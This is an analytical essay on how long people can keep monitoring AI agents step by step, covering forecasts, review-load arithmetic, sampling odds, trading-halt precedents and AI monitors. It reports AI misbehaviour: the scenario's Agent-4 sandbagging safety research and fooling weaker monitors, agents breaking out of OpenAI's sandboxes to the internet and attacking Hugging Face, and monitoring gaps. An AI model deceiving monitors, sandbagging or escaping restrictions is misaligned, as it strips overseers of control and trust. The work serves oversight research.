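Step-by-step monitoring ends by April, about a month after the superhuman coder arrives and eight months before superintelligence. Between April and September, the staff also lose their general understanding of what the agents have found out. The interval lasts about three months if counted from when every researcher manages a team, or a little over a year if counted from Agent-1's first useful coding.

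OpenBrain could not have prevented this by hiring. On one reading of the scenario, a person needs three days to check what one copy does in a day. Reviewing the work of 200,000 copies would then take 600,000 people on duty at all times, and the company had about 3,000 staff a year earlier. In June the researchers start working longer hours and in shifts around the clock. This keeps work from piling up overnight, but a company can make that change only once, and the agents' output keeps growing.

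The staff also can no longer read the agents' reasoning. In March 2027, OpenBrain lets its model pass long lists of numbers back to itself instead of written words. AI 2027 calls this neuralese and estimates that it could carry over a thousand times as much information as a written token, which carries about 17 bits. Researchers then have to ask the model to translate its own thoughts, or try to interpret them with limited tools.

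AI 2027 reported in April 2025 that no leading company was known to have put neuralese into its best models. It says that if the first AIs to automate AI research still reason in mostly honest English, misbehaviour will be much easier to notice and its scenario will be too pessimistic. Reasoning in English would greatly help AI monitors, which can search text quickly. People still could not monitor the work step by step, because the agents of early 2027 would write as much as 12 million people could read.

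### Computing power for monitoring

Dean expects the leading company to spend 2–4% of its computing power on monitoring. His rule of thumb is that a monitor that needs a tenth as much computing power to run as the models it watches checks half of their text, so monitoring uses a twentieth as much computing power as the work it covers. He labels this part of his supplement a best guess, not an informed forecast.

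His numbers do not quite follow from the rule, which he means to apply to agents that serve customers and agents that do research. These agents took up 34% of computing power in 2024 and take up 19% at the end of 2027, so monitoring should fall from 1.7% to about 1%. His table has it rising to 4%, probably because he also counted experiments and other internal work.

More importantly, the budget covers machines but doesn't show how many alerts people can handle. At the end of 2027, the monitors would read about 130 million tokens a second from the research agents alone. If they raised one alert per billion tokens, staff would receive nearly eight alerts a minute. At five minutes per alert, OpenBrain would need about 39 reviewers on duty, which it could easily afford. Ten times as many alerts would require about 390 reviewers, which would be much harder to afford, while a monitor that raised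 a tenth as many alerts might miss something important.

The scenario gives OpenBrain better coverage than Dean's rule would. Copies of Agent-3 check every line of code that Agent-4 writes, but Agent-4 is much smarter and can look good to them. Indirect evidence gives Agent-4 away. Adding random noise to Agent-4 makes it better at some safety research, as if it had been doing the work badly on purpose. Probes of its internal computations also detect thoughts about deception where the topic is irrelevant. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4, but others at the company consider the evidence inconclusive.

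### Later dates and slower progress

The forecasts have changed several times, and the changes affect the interval in two ways. People have more time before the rush begins if a superhuman coder arrives later, and the rush lasts longer if progress after that arrival is slower.

The date the superhuman coder arrives matters far more for human monitoring than the speed of progress from there to superintelligence. OpenBrain's staff can no longer check most of the agents' work a month after their superhuman coder arrives, so slower progress from its arrival to superintelligence would hardly help people follow the agents' steps. Because useful agents already exist, each year of delay in the coder's arrival adds about a year to the monitorable interval, unless there are too many agents to monitor before then.

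The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which came out in December, changed both. With Lifland's settings, it put the superhuman coder roughly three to five years later than the model behind the scenario had. The authors account for a five-year shift as follows:

- about two years because AI speeds up research less before coding is fully automated
- about one year because the leading company's computing power and staff grow more slowly
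- about one year because the model now includes the computing power that experiments need
- about one year from other changes to the settings, mostly about how fast time horizons grow

The two-year item is partly a correction of mistakes in the earlier model, which did not properly account for research getting harder as the easy discoveries run out. A programming error also exaggerated how much AI was helping along the way.

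Progress after the superhuman coder is also slower in the new model's median case. In the earlier model, each doubling of the research speed-up took about 30% less time than the one before. In the new model, each doubling takes 20% more time than the last if better research judgment is the only driver, although the doublings still get faster in 38% of simulations. Lifland adjusted the results by hand and gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow full coding automation within a year and a 60% chance within three years.

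Kokotajlo and Lifland then moved their forecasts earlier again in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026). Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder is a slightly weaker milestone than a superhuman coder, reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Both men now thought time horizons were doubling every four to four and a half months instead of every five and a half. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, because he was so impressed by a new model, Claude Opus 4.6.

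By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had moved the dates slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They judged that the real world was moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. An automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of that pace, or in early 2028 at 60%. They also forecast somewhat slower progress after the automated coder arrives, because their model now accounts for the need to train a new AI before a company can benefit from better research.

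Newer statements point to even earlier dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi discusses the project's further update after a report from METR. He disagrees with the project and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, which implies that the project now puts it higher. In late November, Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, introduced a conversation between Kokotajlo and another researcher, Ege Erdil. Kokotajlo sees a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Erdil puts it at around 20%. Patel adds that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027.

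By the time *AI 2027* came out, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project considered Anthropic's and OpenAI's predictions, such as 2027 and 2028, the most extreme among companies building AI. The personal blog post *2027*, by therandomarchivist, reports that OpenAI has since classified a model called Astra 6.2 as having "High" capabilities for AI self-improvement.

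These expectations, like most published forecasts, are about capabilities rather than speed. But if Dean is roughly right about the chips, agents that can do research alone would outpace their reviewers from the first day.

### Exponential and superexponential curves

Much of the criticism of these models concerns the shape of the curve they use to extend METR's time horizons. On an exponential curve every doubling takes equally long, while on a superexponential curve each doubling takes less time than the last. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months (4 divided by 0.1), so the model forecasts an infinite time horizon on a fixed date.

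The choice of curve moves the results by years. With median settings, the original model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 on a superexponential curve and in September 2028 on an exponential one. When Kokotajlo tried an exponential curve in the December 2025 model, his predicted date for the automated coder moved five years later, to 2034. The date was 2030 if he also assumed time horizons would keep doubling every four months, as they had recently. Lifland revised the AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* in May 2025 after outside feedback and added an analysis of how much the curve matters. His revisions lengthened his timelines noticeably but not greatly.

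The authors reply that a system that beats people at tasks of every length has no finite time horizon, so the curve must eventually shoot upwards. This is a good argument if such systems are possible, but it doesn't show when the curve will do so. In December 2025, Kokotajlo noted that time horizons had grown faster since 2024, but so had scores on other benchmarks, which nobody expects to be superexponential. He thought a more likely explanation than superexponential growth was that companies had rapidly scaled up reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, and that they couldn't keep doing so at the same pace.

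### What a time horizon can predict

Even a perfect forecast of time horizons would not show when an automated coder will arrive, because nobody knows what time horizon it needs. Kokotajlo asked whether a horizon of one month would be enough or whether it would have to be a hundred years. He also noted that METR seems to have used more skilled people to time its longer tasks, and that a model can improve at some tasks and still get a shorter measured horizon. He doubted that these flaws made a large difference, but he was nervous about relying so heavily on one trend.

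The August update answers this criticism by adding two other methods. One extrapolates the growth of AI companies' revenue. The other, which the update prefers, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The update assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially, since an uplift of one means no help. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026. An automated coder would then arrive in about May 2028.

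The starting uplift is hard to measure. METR (2026) reported in February that its new experiment on developer productivity gave unreliable results, because many developers no longer wanted to take part if it meant working without AI. That probably makes the measured benefit too small. Kokotajlo treats an uplift of 1.04, the low end of METR's results, as roughly a lower bound. Anthropic's employees, who may well overestimate how much AI helps them, reported an average of 4. With the rest of Kokotajlo's numbers unchanged, a starting uplift of 4 brings the automated coder forward to about September 2027, while 1.04 delays it to about spring 2030.

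Kokotajlo finds it striking that all three methods give similar dates. The AI Futures Project concedes that its forecasters may have unconsciously chosen numbers that confirmed what they already believed. They tried not to look at the results first, although Lifland saw those of a simplified version before he chose his numbers for uplift. The agreement is some evidence that the forecast does not depend on one peculiar trend, but the same three people, with the same general view of AI, supplied all the inputs.

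### How much faster coding speeds up research

Another objection is that research needs computing power as well as labour, so a company with unlimited coders would soon be waiting for its experiments. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, replies that smarter researchers use computing power more efficiently, and that about half of AI scaling since 2020 has come from better algorithms. But this does not establish how many experiments it will take to find better algorithms. The December 2025 revisions partly vindicated the critics, since accounting for experiments and for AI's smaller contribution to research added about three years.

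In July 2026 METR (2026) used a simple economic formula to estimate how much faster research goes when only coding improves:

U = M^β

Here U is the speed-up in research, M the factor by which the amount of code grows and β the share of their time that researchers spend on coding. If they spend half their time on coding and produce eight times as much code, research goes only 2.8 times as fast. With a hundred times as much code, it goes ten times as fast, which is twice the speed-up that Kokotajlo and Lifland chose for their superhuman coder. Their estimate for that milestone is therefore not obviously too high. The speed-ups of 250 and 2,000 at later milestones are much harder to defend, but human monitoring has already failed by then.

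Brendan Halstead, who co-wrote the August update, suggests that companies may find agents limited by whether people can trust their work and judgment. If agents become trustworthy more slowly than they gain technical skill, uplift will grow more slowly too, because engineers who have to check everything cannot work 20 times as fast. An automated coder would then not arrive until people felt able to stop checking. Halstead thinks the past growth of uplift should already reflect some of this problem, but he considers it plausible that the trend will slow once trust becomes the bottleneck.

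The August forecasts also assume that AI companies move as fast as is technically feasible, without government interference. The authors had not agreed on this assumption before, and some of their earlier forecasts may have allowed for a slowdown while others did not. The August forecasts therefore don't cover a company that makes its agents wait for human reviewers.

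## The view that the interval lasts years

People who expect the interval to last years think that agents have to learn much of their work from real customers and real mistakes, whereas those who forecast a few months assume that an AI company can improve its agents largely inside its own data centres. The first group also expects agents to stay too unreliable, or too expensive, for companies to leave them alone with long tasks. If they are right, people will keep checking agents' work because checking will be worthwhile.

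### The outside world as a speed limit

Cotra and Narayanan debated this in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, published in Asterisk magazine in April 2025. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argued that agents can learn to handle unusual situations, but that much of this learning has to happen in real organisations doing real work. Developers have to wait for the data, and many people don't want to be test subjects in the meantime.

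Narayanan found tools that research a question and write a report more useful than agents that shop online, because shopping agents take actions that can be costly. He calls the difference between what an agent can do and what it does reliably the capability-reliability gap. Owners who can lose money through an agent's mistakes have a reason to keep someone watching it, so the interval would last longer if the gap closed slowly. Narayanan expected AI to transform the economy gradually, over decades.

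Ajeya Cotra, who then advised the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, replied that developers may not need so much real-world data. An agent that first practises millions of times on video games might need only 10,000 real examples, instead of ten million, to learn a lawyer's job. She also suggested that agents are unreliable because they lack one or two abilities, such as noticing and correcting their own mistakes. A model that gained those abilities could become reliable in many jobs at once. Companies might also use their AI mainly to speed up their own research, so that the rest of the world would notice little until late.

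Narayanan accepted that some observations would change his mind. These included an agent that could reliably shop or plan a wedding, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell, and AI companies letting their systems lead teams, handle purchasing and move large sums of money. He thought his claim was too broad for a question on the forecasting platform Metaculus, but that people could test it by watching many such indicators.

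Later developments support Cotra's view of where companies would use AI first. By May 2026 Claude wrote more than four-fifths of the code that Anthropic published, according to Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*. But programmers can test code before they use it, so the figure is weak evidence about purchasing or law, where mistakes do more harm. The article also argues that even a self-improving AI's speed would be limited at first, because some parts of research are much harder to automate than others. For example, an AI may not soon be able to negotiate for a collection of undigitised scientific papers. Such predictions are shaky, though, since designing algorithms also seemed relatively hard to automate until Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve began doing it.

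### What an agent's work costs

The philosopher Toby Ord asked in December 2025 whether agents' costs rise faster than their time horizons. If horizons and the cost of a task both triple every year, agents stay as cheap compared with people as before. If the cost rises faster, agents will become able to do long tasks that no company would pay for. Few companies would then run many agents on such tasks, which would help reviewers keep up.

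Ord divided the cost of a task at a model's 50% time horizon by the length of that horizon in human hours. On a METR chart, human engineers cost about $120 an hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks, but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Ord saw moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, but warned that the prices for the OpenAI models were rough estimates.

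A later reanalysis of METR's data found the opposite. Models completed tasks near their 50% time horizon for about 3% of what a person would cost, and this share had not risen as horizons grew. Horizons still doubled about every three months when the analysis counted only successes that cost less than 1/32 of the human price.

The two methods give different results because Ord used the most that a model may spend on any one task. That budget has to cover tasks much longer than the horizon, but he divided it by the horizon alone. GPT-5 solved tasks of one to two hours for a median of $1.29, while Ord's method implies a budget of more than $10. The reanalysis is more convincing here, so the price of computing alone probably won't hold agents back for long.

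Agents look less cost-effective at improving something that experts have already improved many times. In July METR (2026) proposed measuring this with an expenditure horizon, the budget at which people and an agent achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more on smaller budgets, but people overtake it on larger ones because agents tend to find the easy improvements quickly and then get stuck. Running the agent a second time doesn't help much, since it can find only the same kinds of improvement.

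METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. Two leading contributors told METR how long they had spent on six of their improvements, and a language model estimated the effort behind every record. From these figures, METR estimated that a 1% speed-up took about 16 hours of human work, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

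METR then had six models try to improve on the record from March 2026. The models had 32 chips for experiments, and each run was limited to $10,000 and five days. No improvement by GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.1 held up when retested, so their expenditure horizon was zero. The two best models had horizons above zero, but those figures depend heavily on what METR assumes a person would charge for the same improvement.

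| Model | Speed-up after retesting | Horizon if 1% costs people $1,000 | Horizon if 1% costs $2,500 | Horizon if 1% costs $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 1.5% | $120 | $3,300 | $14,400 |
| GPT-5.5 | about 1% | $160 | $2,300 | $9,400 |

The contest's maintainer thought roughly 70% of the two models' ideas were good enough to adopt, but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs". People had put about $250,000 worth of time into the contest, so an agent that matches $3,300 of it has contributed very little. However, METR tested agents working alone, and a researcher using an agent might do better than either would alone. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* points out that the tests also left out newer models such as Claude Opus 5.

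High costs don't necessarily keep people involved, either. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 versions of the training program. If its run lasted the full five days, it tried one every 11 minutes, which is slow enough for a researcher to look at each. But at $150 an hour, keeping a researcher on duty for five days and nights would cost $18,000, nearly twice as much as the run itself. A company could easily decide to save that money and do without the researcher.

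### Reliability over long tasks

A longer task gives an agent more chances to fail. One model of this puts the probability of success at

P = 2^(−(m/h)^κ)

Here m is the time the task takes a skilled person, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and κ describes how the risk of failure changes during the task. If κ is 1, the risk stays constant, as Ord first proposed. If κ is below 1, the risk falls as the task goes on. Gus Hamilton reanalysed METR's data and found values of about 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and 0.37 for people, who get to know a job as they do it. An agent with a five-hour horizon completes a 40-hour task 5% of the time if κ is 0.7, but 0.4% if κ is 1.

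The forum forecast that month-long autonomous plans will reach even odds of success in about January 2029 uses this model with κ at 0.7. It starts from a horizon of five hours in February 2026 and assumes that the horizon doubles every seven months. A working month of 160 hours is 32 times as long, so the horizon needs five doublings, which take 35 months. The date depends only on the starting horizon and the doubling time, not on κ, because the odds are even whenever m equals h. Results from 2026 suggest that the starting horizon was too short and the doubling time too long.

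In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026) puts the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. He adds that Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks it isn't unreasonable to expect about 100 hours by the end of the year. The table below shows when the horizon would reach 160 hours from each starting point, using the forecast's doubling time and the four-month doubling time that some forecasters now use.

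| Starting point | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours in February 2026 | January 2029 | October 2027 |
| 12 hours in February 2026 | April 2028 | May 2027 |
| 100 hours at the end of 2026 | May 2027 | March 2027 |

An online post, *METR Time Horizons*, gives a similar answer. It estimates that models' time horizons are currently growing tenfold a year. At that pace, they would pass one month around spring 2027 and reach about six months by early 2028.

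The forecast could still come true if progress slowed. Its author gave a 40–50% chance that growth in AI investment would drop sharply by the end of 2027. If horizons doubled only every 24 months from spring 2027, agents would not have even odds of completing month-long plans until about 2033. Companies may also want better than even odds. With κ at 0.7, an agent needs a horizon about five times as long as the task to succeed 80% of the time. That requires another 2.3 doublings, or nine months at the fast rate and 16 months at the slow rate.

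The same forecast offers a better argument for a long interval, which is that a company that cares only about money would still have people check an agent's work partway through a long task. It assumes that an agent needs 80 steps for what a person does in an hour, at $0.22 a step, and that someone paid $150 an hour spends 12 minutes checking the result. Computing then costs $17.60 and checking costs $30. A failed attempt wastes both, so dividing long tasks into pieces saves money. With a 40-hour horizon, an 80-hour task costs about $11,700 per success if the agent attempts it in one go, but about $5,000 if the company splits it into eight pieces and has a person check each one.

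But this is not step-by-step monitoring. At 30 seconds a step, checking all 80 steps would take 40 minutes and cost $100, more than five times as much as the computing. The incentive to check also weakens as computing gets cheaper. At $0.05 a step, the computing for an hour's worth of human work costs $4. If an automatic test can recognise a good result, a company may prefer to let the agent keep retrying without paying anyone to watch. The forecast acknowledges this danger, which is greatest in areas such as programming, where tests are cheap.

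### What forecasting panels expect

Surveys of experts give much later dates for general AI than the AI companies do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) presents answers that its panel gave between 20 April and 11 May. The panel includes AI experts and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. They estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and the year in which this would happen if it did. To count as AGI, a commercially available system has to meet two conditions:

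- It can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% probability that AGI will arrive this century. Assuming it does, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. Superforecasters also gave an 80% probability, with a 50% chance by 2047 under the same assumption. Because the dates assume that AGI arrives this century, the experts' figures imply an overall chance of about 40% by 2050.

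The question is about when panel members will agree, which might be years after such a system first exists. Such questions are also easy to misread. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which launched the panel, the institute revised its report because it had made an error in framing one.

The panel also forecast when a model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. The experts expected the 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. That horizon would reach eight hours in less than one and a half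 doublings. It would take until mid-2030 only if it doubled about once every three years.

The panel made a similar mistake about LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. In a survey that ended in December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on its hard problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The institute had found the same pattern in 2025 on three other benchmarks, covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

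The jump on LiveCodeBench Pro was smaller than it looks, since GPT-5.2 solved five of 15 problems and earlier models together had already solved three. More importantly, Narayanan would expect fast progress on a benchmark, because errors there do no harm. Experts who underestimate progress on benchmarks could still be right about offices and hospitals. But their record is a good reason not to rely on their dates for coding agents, which are the agents most likely to be the first to work faster than people can review.

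### Why general AI may come after monitoring fails

Even if the panel is right about 2050, people could lose track of agents long before then. The panel's definition requires a system to do well in every mainly non-physical occupation, but an organisation's reviewers can fall behind in just one. Cotra drew a similar distinction in her debate with Narayanan. AI may take a long time to replace every job, because the most cautious employers adopt it last, but she was asking where the first explosive consequences could appear.

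If each agent takes 60 steps an hour and checking each step takes 30 seconds, a company with ten reviewers on duty can just keep up with twenty agents. Those agents might only update software packages, a job that takes a person half an hour each time. If the company adds a twenty-first agent, its reviewers start to fall behind, even though none of the agents can do any other job.

A late date for AGI supports one part of the case for a long interval. As long as skilled people remain better than agents at most jobs, a reviewer can usually tell whether a step is sensible. That limits how long each check takes, but it doesn't limit the number of steps.

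### How strongly AI speeds up its own development

In 2023 the researcher Tom Davidson published a model for estimating how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. The model is compute-centric, meaning that it forecasts what AI can do mainly from the computing power available for training it, with better software counted as extra computing power. According to *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, his median estimate was 2.9 years, with an 80% interval from 0.8 to 12.5 years.

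If AI had reached the 20% mark in mid-2026, his median would put full automation in about mid-2029, and his interval would run from spring 2027 to the end of 2038. People would probably lose the ability to monitor agents step by step between those two marks, when agents did a large share of the work but not all of it. The model doesn't show when that would happen. The model also concerns what AI could readily automate, so a company that adopts agents slowly would have longer.

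Davidson, who now works at the research organisation Forethought, has since concentrated on a faster possibility. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, he considers what would happen if AI could do research as well as a top human scientist. He thinks perhaps only dozens of top researchers drive the biggest innovations today, whereas a company could run thousands or millions of copies of such an AI. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes three ways AI could feed its own growth: writing better software, designing better chips, and building more chips with the help of robots. The software loop could probably speed up first because it needs no new factories.

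Whether such a loop runs away depends on how much each round of progress contributes to the next. If doubling research effort more than doubles the efficiency of AI software, each improvement makes the next one come sooner, but if the gain is less than double, progress slows unless people keep adding researchers or chips. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the technologist and novelist Naam estimated that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) also finds runaway growth harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. It points to the time each round takes. If training and testing a new model takes six months, for example, AI can improve itself in this way only twice a year.

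Naam still expects AI to progress far faster than almost any other technology, and he admits he may be underestimating it, as other forecasters have. His argument makes the most sudden endings to the interval less likely, but it doesn't establish that the interval will last several more years. Even without an intelligence explosion, a steadily doubling review load can use up a company's spare capacity.

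Newer evidence suggests that the loop is already stronger than many thought. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast by October 2026 as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's best guess is that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic using its own AI in research. If the speed-up was exactly twofold, AI was adding about 0.8 years of progress to each calendar year.

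In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent progress from accelerating further.

This doesn't refute Naam, because AI could double the pace of research once and then add little more. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) notes that it also applies only to certain tasks. Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure from the public version, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. But the evidence weakens Narayanan's claim that the outside world sets the pace, at least for research inside an AI company. His argument remains much stronger for businesses in which agents deal with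 customers, handle money and bear the consequences of their mistakes.

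## The view that supervision can change form and the pace can be chosen

Another view is that people can still supervise agents after losing track of their individual steps, so forecasts of when that will happen, whether in a few months or several years, focus on the wrong test. A manager doesn't read every email an employee sends, and a company can supervise its agents in much the same way. It can set limits in advance, have people approve only the actions that can't be undone, check a sample of the rest and use AI monitors to direct people's attention. A related argument is that companies and governments decide how fast agents improve and how many of them run, so they have some control over when people lose track.

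Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, want companies to record only the events that matter and to concentrate monitoring where mistakes would do the most harm. An agent that checks loan applications deserves far more attention than one that summarises meetings, but at present what companies monitor tends to depend on their engineering budgets. Network security teams learned long ago to record only a fraction of traffic, for example one data packet in every thousand. But they had decades to develop their methods, and Srikumar and Nguyen think companies deploying agents don't have that long.

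### What each change does to the review load

Most of these methods reduce q, the share of steps that people check, in the formula for review load, L = N × r × q × t. Suppose a firm has ten reviewers on duty and 200 agents that each take 60 steps an hour, for a total of 12,000 steps an hour. The table shows the load under plausible but invented rates.

| What people check | Checks per hour | Time per check | Load |
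|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 12,000 | 30 seconds | 100 |
| Irreversible actions only (1 step in 20) | 600 | 2 minutes | 20 |
| Irreversible actions, after limits rule out four-fifths of them | 120 | 2 minutes | 4 |
| A random sample of the other steps (1 in 50) | about 240 | 30 seconds | 2 |
| Steps that an AI monitor flags (1 in 200) | 60 | 3 minutes | 3 |

The last three rows add up to 9, so ten reviewers can just keep up, although over 96% of the steps go unseen. Approvals and flags take longer per check because the reviewer has to find out what the agent was trying to do.

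The firm will soon have to adjust these rates if it keeps adding agents. If their number doubles every four months, it will have 1,600 after a year. It can still sample about 240 steps an hour by checking one in 400 instead of one in 50. But it can't require approval for a smaller share of the irreversible actions without giving up the method. There would be 960 of these actions an hour, enough to occupy 32 reviewers. The firm would have to tighten its limits to allow fewer of them, which would make its agents less useful.

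Agents also have more ways to act than they used to. Srikumar and Nguyen report that tools for acting directly, such as those for editing files, running code or making payments, rose from 27% of the tools agents use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. People can undo most file edits, so the share of irreversible actions must be much lower. Still, the need for approvals may grow faster than the number of agents.

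Sampling has a different weakness. If an agent misbehaves for k steps and people check a random share s of all steps, the chance that they see at least one of the bad ones is

P = 1 − (1 − s)^k

When people check one step in 50, they have an 87% chance of noticing misbehaviour that lasts 100 steps, but only a 2% chance of catching an isolated bad step. If they check one in 400, the chance of noticing the longer episode falls to 22%. Sampling is therefore good for finding repeated misbehaviour, but it will almost always miss a single disastrous action, so it has to be combined with approvals or limits.

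Limits work only if agents can't bypass them. In September OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted research environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws and configuration mistakes that let them escape and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the problems, but it had evidently been relying on limits that its own agents could get around.

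### Automated trading as a precedent

Stock exchanges had to supervise machines too fast for people to follow well before language models existed. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell sharply and mostly recovered within about half an hour. A joint report published that September by the two main market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, describes how a large fund used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The fund set the program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. An earlier sale of the same size had taken the fund more than five hours, but this one took about 20 minutes.

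The program sped up because rapid trading among other programs raised the volume. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders exchanged about 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange then stopped trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and soon began to recover. Nobody could have understood the situation and acted in those few seconds, but people had chosen the safeguard's rule beforehand. Many individual shares kept falling for several more minutes because the stock exchanges had no common safeguard of this kind. Researchers have since disputed how much of the crash the fund's sale caused.

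Smaller events of this sort were common. In *Abrupt Rise of New Machine Ecology Beyond Human Response Time*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013) searched price data from 2006 to early 2011 for crashes and spikes in which a price moved in the same direction at least ten times in a row and changed by more than 0.8% in less than 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520, about 14 per trading day. For comparison, a chess grandmaster needs roughly 0.65 seconds just to notice that her king is in danger.

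Regulators introduced trading pauses and automatic checks rather than trying to make people faster. Since 2013, the "limit up-limit down" rule has kept the price of most large American shares within 5% of its average over the previous five minutes for most of the day. If a price stays stuck at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes, which gives people time to decide what to do. Another rule requires brokers to check orders automatically before sending them.

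These measures have not prevented every failure. In August 2012, faulty software at the broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm about $460 million. The SEC later found that Knight's controls were inadequate, and that staff had not acted on 97 emails an internal system sent them about the fault before the market opened. OpenAI's staff similarly saw warning signs before its agents attacked Hugging Face. Halts can also cause confusion. On 24 August 2015, exchanges halted trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds, which made it harder for traders to work out what the funds were worth.

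The precedent supports setting limits in advance, but trading is much easier to limit than most of the work that companies want from agents. An exchange can compare the current price with the price a few minutes earlier, but no single number shows that an agent has misunderstood a contract or copied a file it should have left alone. Exchanges can also cancel trades, as they did with over 20,000 after the 2010 crash, whereas nobody can recall a leaked document. Stopping a market is also fairly safe, while an agent stopped halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable.

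Some people argue that companies should rely on sandboxes and restricted permissions instead of monitoring agents as they act. Srikumar and Nguyen reply that this works only for failures that somebody has predicted. Exchanges could write a good rule after 2010 because they knew what a crash looked like. Companies know far less about how agents fail, so they need a way to notice failures nobody predicted.

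### AI monitors

An AI monitor can read at the same speed as the agents it watches, so its speed matters less than the computing power it uses, which can be small. Anthropic uses models it calls constitutional classifiers to check other models' output for violations of its policies. Srikumar and Nguyen report that the company cut the extra computing power this needs from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a thorough one only on what looked risky. If the light check added 0.5% and passed one item in 50 to the thorough check, for example, the total would be 0.5% + 23%/50, or just under 1%. The reported figure is below the 2–4% of computing power that *AI 2027* assumes for monitoring.

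But the thorough check can't catch anything the cheap one doesn't pass on. The classifiers also look for a known list of violations, usually in a conversation, whereas a monitor for agents has to judge whether a long series of individually harmless steps adds up to something dangerous. Google DeepMind seems to expect this to be expensive. In June 2026 it published a roadmap for monitoring its internal agents, which write code and act on the company's systems. Srikumar and Nguyen quote the roadmap's warning that containing and overseeing these agents will take "increasingly costly measures". Anthropic's 1% figure therefore shows that clever engineering can make one kind of monitoring cheap, but it is weak evidence about the cost of monitoring agents.

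Coverage is a separate problem, because a monitor can flag only what reaches it. A bank that uses agents to sign up new customers would have to record their reasoning, tool use and messages to other agents. Storing all of this is expensive, and other companies hold much of it and don't share it. Even a developer that controls its own systems can have gaps in its monitoring. METR and Redwood Research reported in October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses at OpenAI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one of them could have left hundreds of agents' actions unmonitored. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this. OpenAI also reported that its September tests had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet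 while hiding from its monitors.

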